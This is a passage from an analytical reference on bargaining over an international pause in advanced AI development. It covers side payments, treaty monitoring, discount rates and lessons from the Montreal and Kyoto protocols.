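The follower gains only 0.04 by racing against a paused leader, while the leader loses 0.23. Roussel and colleagues do not discuss side payments, but on these numbers both would be better off than under Subversion if the leader paid the follower between 0.04 and 0.23 to pause. A threat to race in reply would work less well. The follower would rather pause than end up in a mutual race, but the leader gets 0.50 by staying paused and 0.47 by racing in reply, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat.

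Giving the loser a share of the gains would have a similar effect to a payment. In this example, if the loser received half the value of a safe victory, the follower's threshold would fall from 1.57 to 0.29 and the follower would join the pause. The winner would again have to keep its word.

These payments are probably too small, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. A mutual pause therefore resembles a slow, careful race in which the follower keeps a 27 per cent chance of winning. A pause that froze the ranking would offer the follower less, so the follower would ask for more in return. Followers are not always the reckless party, however. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

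Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government puts the harm above 1.57 times the value of winning, or above whatever the right threshold is.

### How long a pause can last

Gan (2026), in the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, begins with two countries that have agreed to a 36-month pause and asks how long neither would gain from a breakout, a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back. Gan offers the result as a test for proposals such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's design for a five-year pause. The response window is the time the other party has to respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive.

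Each country values survival at 1 point and full control over the outcome at 4 more. If both advance or both pause, each has half the control, so each would lose 3 points in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. A country also loses 0.8 points by advancing or 0.2 by pausing.

| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
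|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance.

Monitoring changes the calculation because a country caught in time falls back from 3.2 to the race payoff of 1.0. Suppose inspectors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. Cheating does not pay if

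m × w ≥ ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)]

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. Each country gives up 27 points per unit of m, or 0.86 points at that minimum. Since each gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, both are willing to accept that loss.

The pause therefore holds only if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses to the monitoring needed for deterrence. With a gain of 1.5 points, neither will support monitoring that produces more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of 0.383 / 0.056 months, or 6.89 months using the unrounded rate, which Gan calls the critical window.

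The window, which is the time the follower would need to catch up if it broke the pause, shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap stays the same. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work, but that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a later breakout goes faster. The follower could catch up in 8.61 months after a year of compliance, and in 5.74 months after two years. The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would refuse to pay for enough monitoring.

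| Terms of the pause | Critical window (months) | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.79 | Never |

Under matched safety research, the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so each country has more to lose by cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal holds until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled end of the pause would come before a breakout could succeed.

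A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the two could not sustain a pause. A pause between near equals is therefore less contentious but harder to police.

The dates depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario, though the lag is close to the six-to-eight-month gap between published Chinese and American models.

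Deterrence is also a weak standard. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, so at this minimum level of monitoring a breakout still has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. A government that wanted to hold that chance to 10 per cent would have to give up about 5.2 points at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the deal.

The model's results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that a follower that passes the frozen leader wins something decisive, though in the paper's simulation a leader that waits out the 36 months before restarting still reaches the final milestone first. The second is that the catastrophe risks in the payoffs are milder than those in the simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With the simulation's risks, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response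 to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race survivable. The pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the simulated risk of full-speed development is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less, and the deal lasts only until month 0.1.

### What unequal shares do to the pause

A leader with a head start would probably win more than half the control in a race, so Gan also tests a 60–40 split in the leader's favour. With that split, the critical window rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months, and the pause can last only until month 2.9.

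The follower's payoffs explain the drop. In the model, a pause preserves the shares each side would have in a race, so the follower now gets 0.9 × 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.14 from cooperation and 0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76 from a race. Its gain from the deal is therefore 1.38 instead of 1.5, while a successful breakout would still give it full control, worth 3.2. This makes the follower more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for the monitoring that would prevent cheating. The leader gains 1.62 from the deal and does not have this problem, but a pact needs both sides to take part.

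Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 points on condition that both comply throughout. The paper does not consider such a payment. The figures below for payments, shared bills and cheaper monitoring are this reference's own calculations from the paper's formulas and reported catch-up times.

| Arrangement, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 | Critical window (months) | The pause lasts until about |
|---|---|---|
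| No payment | 11.2 | Month 3 |
| Leader pays 0.2 while both comply | 8.3 | Month 13 |
| Leader pays 0.45 while both comply | 6.6 | Month 20 |
| Leader pays 0.2 even during an undetected breakout | 9.8 | Month 8 |
| Leader takes over part of the follower's monitoring bill | 10.3 | Month 6 |
| No payment, monitoring at half the cost | 5.6 | Month 25 |

The payment of 0.2 raises the follower's gain to 1.58 and lowers the leader's to 1.42. Because the follower now has more to lose, it needs less monitoring, and each side's monitoring costs fall from 1.28 to 0.98 points. The leader saves 0.30 points and pays 0.2, so it comes out ahead even at the start, when the pause would have held without any payment.

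If the follower can keep collecting payments while it cheats in secret, the pause ends around month 8 instead of month 13. The leader would do better to withhold payment until inspectors confirm compliance. Taking over part of the monitoring bill helps least, because the follower receives that benefit whether it cheats or not. If the leader pays more than about 0.45 points, it has so little left to gain from the deal that it becomes the party tempted to break out.

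The calculation assumes that one government can transfer points to another without loss. Money might come close to meeting this assumption, but chips would not, because they would also shorten the follower's catch-up time and use up part of the response window that the transfer was meant to protect.

### Who would pay whom

Another model has the concession going the other way. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips with built-in devices for proving how their owners use them. Each side gets 1 point from an equal agreement and nothing from losing the race or from a catastrophe. A party does better to stay in the agreement if

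value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

With a prize of 1.5 points and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a party gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. The same threshold applies to joining the deal. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 points from the race, so it turns down an equal deal worth 1 point to each party. The follower expects only 0.27 points from the race, so it could give the leader a tenth of a point to join and still be far better off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that followers offer concessions of this kind.

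The two models make different predictions because they assume different agreements. An equal agreement takes away the leader's advantage, so the leader needs compensation. The 60–40 pause preserves that advantage, so the follower needs compensation. The ceiling and the pause described at the beginning differ in the same way. Negotiators who chose a limit halfway between the two might need only a small payment from one side to the other.

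A follower that gives up the race for money also risks losing the later payments. If the leader keeps advancing, it may eventually get so far ahead that the follower can no longer threaten to catch up, leaving the leader no reason to pay. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower stays out of one line of research. The shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. When the prize is large, such a bargain works only if the gap is moderate, because a follower that is very close would rather try to win and one that is very far behind has no threat to make. A mutual pause reduces the risk that the leader will abandon the deal, because the leader stops too, but the follower still depends on the leader's good faith after the pause ends.

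### What the models leave out

None of these models of a pause includes bargaining over the shares. Gan fixes the shares of control in advance and lets the leader propose only the amount of monitoring. Both countries want the least monitoring that works, so they have nothing to bargain over. Aarne and Petrie's agreement assumes equal shares. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when rivals rush to act first, also assumes the two players are identical. Such models can show that a given division would fail, but not whether the parties would find a better one or how long each would hold out for the division it prefers, as in Fearon's standoffs.

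The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A payment to a government also may not reach the developer that lost sales, and a developer that expects no compensation can lobby against the deal.

The models also mostly leave out how much states value future payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. Gan's model settles all payoffs at the end of a round, and Gan notes that if states discounted future payoffs, late detection would deter them less and more monitoring would be needed. However, repeated renewals could make cooperation easier by giving states more future benefits to lose if they cheat. The monitoring cost also excludes what a country reveals by letting inspectors in.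 The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom the paper cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

The growth of computing power is another fixed input in Gan's model, although an agreement could limit it. If both sides stopped adding chips, the window in the model would not shrink, and the 18.9-month deadline would disappear. They would then have to agree on how many chips each could keep.

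### Whether distribution is the real obstacle

Some writers think disputes over who gains and who pays are secondary. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and separately Robin Young, argue that the race is a trust dilemma. As Roussel and colleagues summarize their case, racing raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that mutual restraint is the only rational choice for a state. If they are right, each side would pause once it believed the other would, so the remedy is for each to reassure the other.

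That describes the Trust world. Under the formulas for the four worlds, at an uncertainty of 0.2, Trust exists only while the leader's chance of winning is below 64 per cent. At 0.1, the limit is 79 per cent. These limits do not depend on the size of the winner's advantage. Beyond them, no level of harm from losing control produces a world in which both states need only reassurance. As that harm grows, a mutual race gives way to Subversion, where the follower would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause, and then to a mutual pause. Trust therefore describes a race between near equals well, but explains less as the leader pulls ahead.

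The case for verification as the main obstacle is stronger. In the 60–40 example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about month 25, further than any side payment could. Doubling the cost rules out even an equal pact. On these numbers, a government choosing where to spend its effort would start by making inspections cheaper. But how much inspection a deal needs depends partly on the shares. At the baseline cost, moving from equal shares to 60–40 shortens the pause by 16 months, even with the same technology for detecting cheating. An observer who saw such a pact fail might blame weak verification, although better terms for the follower would have made the existing verification sufficient for another ten months.

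A third view is that governments do not yet believe in the danger, and that agreement would follow quickly if they did. Two of the models support this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause once losing control would be harmful enough, whatever the gap between them. In Aarne and Petrie's, with a prize of 1.5, even a party certain to win gains nothing by cheating once the risk of catastrophe exceeds one third. (Their text gives a different threshold, which does not follow from their inequality.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this overstates the case, because a party with a large enough lead could use some of it to make its own AI safer.

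However, greater fear does not always help. At the highest risks in Gan's simulation, the leader is too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout, and the follower knows it. Both governments would also have to become afraid. If only the leader does, it will want to pause while the follower still prefers to race. The leader will then have to compensate the follower for holding back, which turns their disagreement about the danger into a dispute over how much each side gets.

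## How stakes and discount rates compare with trade and climate bargaining

A shared limit on AI would redistribute money, as a trade deal does, and reduce a danger to everyone, as a climate deal does. But the parties' relative power might change faster during the talks than it does in trade or climate bargaining, and anyone would be able to undo less afterwards. AI negotiators would probably discount each year much more heavily than climate negotiators, but they could also meet far more often, so the two groups would differ less in how much they discount the wait between meetings.

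The evidence varies in quality. For trade, *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (Ossa, 2014) calculated what governments would lose in a worldwide trade war. For climate, *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists on how heavily governments should discount the distant future. For AI, Jones in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) chose their own assumptions and worked out how much danger would be worth accepting under them.

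| | Trade | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | A trade war costs governments 2.9% of welfare on average; further talks could add 0.5% | $1 million of damage avoided in a century is worth $249,000 today at a 1.4% discount rate, $12,000 at 4.5% | From 0.5% more productivity over ten years to human extinction |
| When costs fall | At once, on industries that lose protection | Mostly in the coming decades | At once, in lost sales, idle chips and delayed medical advances |
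| When benefits come | Within a few years | Over decades and centuries | Within months or years if the danger is close |
| Reversibility | High: governments can change tariffs back | Low for warming, high for policy | High for a pause; low for a lost lead; none for extinction |
| Can the parties divide the good? | Yes, tariff by tariff | They can divide cuts and money, but all share one climate | They can divide revenue, chips and access, but not a decisive lead |
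| How fast relative power shifts | Over years or decades | Over decades | Possibly within months |

The trade figures come from a model fitted to trade data. The climate figures apply two economists' preferred discount rates to a round sum. The low figure for AI is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which Chatham House, a London think tank, cites as one of the most conservative. The entries without numbers are judgements, and the entry for how fast power shifts in AI is a forecast.

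### What trade wars cost and trade talks gain

Ossa modelled seven economies and 33 farming and manufacturing industries, using trade and tariff data from 2007. In his main version, government welfare is real income, with more weight given to industries with political influence. A government that raised its tariffs to its preferred level, about 62 per cent on average, would gain 1.9 per cent in welfare if nobody retaliated, and each of the others would lose 0.7 per cent. If all of them retaliated, every government would lose welfare, with losses of 2.0 per cent for the United States and 3.4 per cent for China.

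Efficient talks that began during such a trade war would raise each government's welfare by 3.6 per cent. Talks that began from the actual tariffs of 2007 would add only 0.5 per cent, because earlier negotiations had already secured about 85 per cent of the possible gains. Trade negotiators therefore bargain over the small gains that remain and keep a working agreement if talks fail, whereas failed AI talks would leave states and firms racing to develop the technology.

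All of these losses are model predictions. The economist Lashkaripour separates studies that measure the cost of tariffs governments have imposed from models that predict the cost of a full tariff war, and places Ossa's work among the models. The predictions depend on how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If buyers switch about twice as readily as Ossa estimated, the average predicted loss from a trade war drops from 2.9 to 0.8 per cent.

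The gains from trade are also unusually easy to divide. Suppose the United States taxes Japanese goods and Japan subsidises American ones. At the right rates, income moves from Japan to the United States, and buyers in both countries face the same relative prices as before. Tariffs can therefore serve as side payments, and in Ossa's simulated talks they give every government the same percentage gain. Free trade would not equalise the gains; the Indian government, for example, would lose 0.9 per cent by moving to it from the tariffs of 2007. A compute threshold is adjustable too, but it is a single number, so it would give negotiators far fewer ways to even out the gains than thousands of separate tariffs do.

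A government's stake can also differ from its people's. In the simulated talks that start from 2007 tariffs, the Chinese government gains 0.5 per cent by its own measure, but real income in China falls by 1.6 per cent. A government that gave extra weight to its AI firms could similarly refuse a limit that would benefit most of its citizens.

Ossa's model compares outcomes at a single moment, so it gives no discount rate for trade negotiators. Climate economics offers a particular kind of discount rate.

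### How heavily economists discount climate damage

The best-known dispute is between Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, and the American economist William Nordhaus. Stern argued from ethics for a central discount rate of 1.4 per cent, while Nordhaus argued from investors' actual returns for 4.5 per cent. A benefit a century away is worth 20 times as much today at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Two governments that agreed on every fact about the climate could therefore disagree about whether an emissions cut was worth making.

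Many economists build up the rate from three parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth)

Pure time preference is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. Drupp and colleagues asked for each part separately. The median answers were 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 for the elasticity and 1.6 per cent for growth, which together give a discount rate of 2.1 per cent.

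Of the economists, 181 also gave an overall rate, which they did not have to calculate with the formula. The median was 2 per cent and the mean 2.27, with answers from 0 to 10. More than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. Most did not follow the formula exactly, and many wrote that uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature called for something different. The economists therefore agreed much more on a workable rate than on the reasons for it.

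The survey is good evidence of what specialists recommend for public projects, but it does not measure how governments behave in negotiations, where ministers may care much less about the year 2126. Using 2 per cent as a climate negotiator's discount rate assumes that the government follows its economists' advice.

The formula also shows why a single discount rate should not carry over from climate to AI. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, the survey's median values for the other two parts would give a discount rate of 10.5 per cent. The rate would be higher because people expected to be much richer soon and so put less value on extra income later, not because they were more short-sighted. It would apply to money, but not to the chance of staying alive.

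### When the stake includes survival

Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might end humanity. A further year of using it is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Using standard figures for the value of a life, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption for the average American. At 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk is then at most 1.67 per cent a year. Jones tries risks of 1 and 2 per cent, but calls these values "completely made up". A 2 per cent risk is above the limit, so society should stop at once in that case.

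If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, society should keep running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on how fast extra income loses its value. With an elasticity of 1, the median in the climate survey, society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With an elasticity of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance. The discount rate doesn't affect these results because Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive immediately.

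Jones has one planner decide for everyone, but his formula is also relevant to a dispute between a leader and a follower. He points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so should be more willing to gamble. With an elasticity of 2, people who consume half as much as the average American would accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year, compared with 1.67 per cent for the average American. If the follower is the poorer country, it could agree with the leader about the danger and still want to go faster.

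In a second version, the benefits arrive over time and the discount rate does matter. A lower rate can either reduce or increase the extinction risk that society should accept. Suppose AI brought unlimited consumption at once, and the elasticity was 2. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, net of the birth rate, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 7.1 per cent. At a net rate of −0.45 per cent, which gives the future more weight, the limit would fall to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more of what society valued. But if AI also halved the death rate, giving the future more weight would raise the limit from 30 to 91 per cent.

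Bostrom reaches a related result by asking when people alive today should want superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would stop ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years, an immediate launch would raise life expectancy only if that risk were no more than 33 per cent. These calculations consider life expectancy alone, and he later adds discounting, risk aversion and the option of waiting while safety improves.

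His tables give the best delay before launch for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The last column assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now.

| Starting risk, and how fast safety work reduces it | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% rate, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
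| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | None | 29.1 years | None |

A higher discount rate favours a longer delay to advanced AI when the benefit is a longer life, because most of the extra years lie far in the future while the danger is immediate. A large enough improvement in the quality of life reverses this, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. A lower discount rate nearly always favours stricter limits in climate policy, but in AI it could lead a government to want either a longer or a shorter pause, depending on what it expects AI to deliver.

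Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for other work, which removes much of the usual case for caution. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's narrower point about conflicting interests does not depend on his numbers. Other things equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Countries contain these groups in different proportions, so they could want pauses of different lengths even if none of them cared who won.

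### Three things called impatience

A negotiator who says there is no time to lose could mean any of three things. Their side may value later benefits less, whatever happens in between, which is called time preference. It may think the agreement could become moot, for instance because somebody builds the system the deal was meant to prevent or new training methods make a compute threshold useless. Or it may expect its bargaining position to weaken, so that signing the same deal later would give it a smaller share.

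The first two combine into a discount factor for each negotiating round:

discount factor = exp(−(r + h) × t)

Here r is the yearly rate of time preference, h is the yearly hazard rate of the deal becoming moot, and t is the length of a round in years. The formula applies h continuously, so an h of 60 per cent means a 45 per cent chance that the deal becomes moot within a year, and an average of 20 months before it does.

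| Case | r | h | Length of round | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | 2% | 0 | 5 years | 0.90 |
| AI talks | 10% | 60% | 3 months | 0.84 |
| AI talks if the deal cannot become moot | 10% | 0 | 3 months | 0.98 |
| AI talks with yearly rounds | 10% | 60% | 1 year | 0.50 |

The 2 per cent rate is the economists' median recommendation, and five years is the interval at which countries renew their pledges under the Paris climate agreement. The AI values are illustrative assumptions. Ten per cent is roughly the return investors might demand from a risky business. Nobody has measured h.

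On these values, the yearly discount rate is 35 times higher for AI than for climate, but the discount factors per round are close. They would be equal if an AI round took about seven and a half weeks. AI negotiators who met only once a year would lose half the value of a deal between meetings. The timetable therefore matters more for AI talks than for climate talks, and governments can change it more easily than they can change their patience.

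The chance that the bargain becomes moot also reduces the advantage of being patient. By Rubinstein's formula, if offers follow each other quickly, a party with a 2 per cent discount rate would get 83 per cent of the gains when bargaining with a rival whose rate is 10 per cent. If both also face an h of 60 per cent, their total rates are 62 and 70 per cent, and the patient party's share falls to 53 per cent.

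That result assumes that a moot deal leaves both parties with nothing. This is reasonable if a catastrophe makes the deal moot, but if the leader wins the race safely, it may do as well as under the deal. In that case, only time preference makes the leader discount a later deal, so its discount factor is 0.98, while the follower's remains 0.84. Only the follower would then have reason to make concessions, even if both warned that time was running out.

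### Loss of position

An expected loss of position works differently, because what one side loses the other gains. Suppose a deal is worth 100 points. Today it would give the leader 60 and the follower 40, but both expect that in three months the follower will be strong enough to get 50. At a discount factor of 0.84, 50 points in three months are worth 42 today, so the follower prefers to wait even though it discounts heavily. The leader would lose 18 points by waiting, about ten from discounting and eight from its weaker position.

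The leader could avoid the delay by offering slightly more than 42 points now. But a follower that expected to grow even stronger might demand more later, which is the commitment problem again. Neither shorter rounds nor greater patience would solve it.

How often this problem arises depends on how fast positions change. In this example, the follower gains from waiting only if its share would rise from 40 to at least 48 in three months. In trade and climate talks, a shift that large would normally take years. In AI, the speed depends on whether progress stays steady, a distinction the philosopher Toby Ord makes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could pull many effective years ahead.

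Gan gives numbers for such a bend, which he describes as illustrative, and takes the timing from a published scenario. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a three-month lead near the end amounts to half of the total progress.

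The record so far looks more like the steady case, because recent tests put the gap between Chinese and American models close to its average since 2023. On that record, neither government would improve its position much by waiting three months, and the main loss from delay would come from discounting. A government that expects the trend to bend sharply has a much stronger reason to hold out or to race, and past data cannot disprove that expectation.

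### What firms have at stake

Firms' stakes are easier to measure, because investors demand figures. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) on one unnamed source. Both figures are recent sales projected over a full year, so neither is an audited total. Investment is larger. Chatham House cites industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending in 2026 by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Tom's Hardware has since counted about $725 billion in plans from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone, though some of that money pays for things other than AI.

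The terms of a shared limit would determine how much of this it put at risk. A pause in training would let firms keep selling the models they already have, so most current revenue would continue for a while. But firms would lose the growth they expected from better models, and they would have less use for their expensive equipment. If the $527 billion of equipment lost its value evenly over five years, each month in which all of it stood idle would waste about $9 billion. The real loss would be much smaller, since most chips can run existing models for customers instead of training new ones.

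A limit would also save money. Chatham House reports that OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run will cost $100 billion. A firm that would spend that much only to keep up with its rivals could be better off if none of them were allowed to. This saving is the closest AI equivalent to the gain from ending a tariff war, and it does not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

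Compensation would depend on which loss the parties counted. American firms earn far more from AI than Chinese firms, so payments for lost sales would go mainly to American firms. Payments for idle investment would be closer to equal. Chatham House gives investment of $98 billion for China in 2025 and $110 billion for the United States, although the Chinese figure is a projection and the American one covers only reported private investment. The United States therefore has reason to prefer compensation based on lost sales, while China has reason to prefer compensation based on idle investment.

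### Whose horizon counts

The people who negotiate for governments and firms may have shorter time horizons than the institutions they represent. Most evidence on these horizons concerns terms of office and ownership. There seem to be no direct estimates of how the people who would negotiate an AI limit discount the future.

Elected leaders have the clearest deadline. The current American presidential term ends in January 2029, which leaves time for about eight three-month rounds but less than half of a five-year one. A president who wants credit for a deal must finish it before then. The deadline can speed up concessions, as the expiry of the American negotiators' authority did in the Kennedy Round. It can also make a president indifferent to a pause whose benefits would come under a successor. Chatham House describes AI as still a peripheral concern for decision-makers and expects durable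 rules only after a crisis, when inaction becomes more politically damaging than coordination. Ord is more hopeful that visible dangers will persuade governments before the threshold, because people will only need to look at what existing systems can do.

Party leaders may be able to wait longer. China removed the term limit on its presidency in 2018, so Xi Jinping has no fixed date by which he must reach a deal. In Fearon's model, that would let him hold out longer for better terms. But a leader who is secure in office may still be impatient. He needs growth and prestige in the near term if he answers to a party, and he has more to lose from a rival's lasting advantage if he expects to stay in power for years. Bostrom's argument about age implies that older leaders on both sides would prefer an earlier launch if they believed that superintelligence could extend their own lives. There is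 no sign that either government reasons this way.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will take years to pay for themselves, even though listed firms report to shareholders every quarter, which suggests a short horizon. The spending shows their investors will wait for a large enough return. It does not reveal a discount rate, because the firms may be patient, expect quick profits, or fear being left behind.

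Founders can take a longer view than ordinary executives when shareholders cannot remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. But a longer view does not by itself make restraint more likely. A founder who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will shape the future may refuse to slow down because they care about the distant future.

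## How past agreements divided burdens and gains

Governments have settled many disputes over who gains and who pays, and the terms show what it took to win over the reluctant side. In some of the cases below, negotiators could divide the gains finely or pay the losers, while in others they had little to offer except a promise. Several agreements also lasted long enough for a follower to narrow the leader's advantage, which made the original shares harder to maintain.

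### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. Under its first version, industrial countries promised to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1999.

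The United States stood to gain a great deal. In May 1987, American officials calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, a benefit they valued at roughly $1.3 trillion. Cutting a further 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700 deaths, which they valued at $106 billion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost the United States about $1 billion. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated that a complete phase-out would cost about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide.

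Sunstein (2008) argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that, on such figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. It therefore needed no compensation, and its threat to go ahead without the others was believable. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide to such decisions. But the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the United States would still have gained even if the estimates contained large errors.

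European governments were more reluctant. The Americans began by asking for cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. The two sides also disagreed about what to count. European firms exported about a third of their output, and a limit on production alone would have protected those exports, because American producers would have needed most of their allowance for customers at home, leaving little to export. The final text limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The Community also won the right to meet its consumption limit jointly. The talks took nine months, even though governments had already negotiated a convention in 1985 that promised research but no cuts.

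Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was among the reluctant Europeans, yet later supported limits on greenhouse gases, which the United States opposed. This reversal suggests that a government's stake in the issue matters more than any general liking for treaties.

The chemical companies that seemed most likely to lose from limits on CFCs could also sell the replacements. The National Academies assumed that the two main families of substitutes would cost two and three times as much as CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986. A rule that bound every competitor would create a market for the more expensive substitutes without sending DuPont's customers to a rival.

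China and India used few CFCs per person but expected to make many more refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption a ten-year grace period, but both countries stayed out. A delay would not pay for the costlier substitutes they would eventually need. In 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so donors cannot rewrite its terms alone.

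Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, and later to refuse those countries' products if they contained CFCs. A country that stayed out could keep using the cheap chemicals but would lose export markets. According to Barrett's theory, such trade restrictions can sustain a treaty with far more members than goodwill could.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals on the original list. The main known breach involved a banned CFC. In 2018, scientists reported that its emissions had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer could withstand the several years of undetected cheating.

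### Fixed targets and self-chosen pledges on climate

Sunstein stresses that greenhouse gases, like CFCs, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can solve either problem alone. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 achieved far less than the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes the difference partly to how the United States judged its own interests and partly to the payoffs each agreement offered.

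The Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries fixed emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, measured against 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

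Kyoto included side payments, but not to the country most likely to refuse. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, although its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet collapse. It could sell the difference to countries that missed their targets. Russia's ratification brought the protocol into force in 2005, more than seven years after negotiators adopted it.

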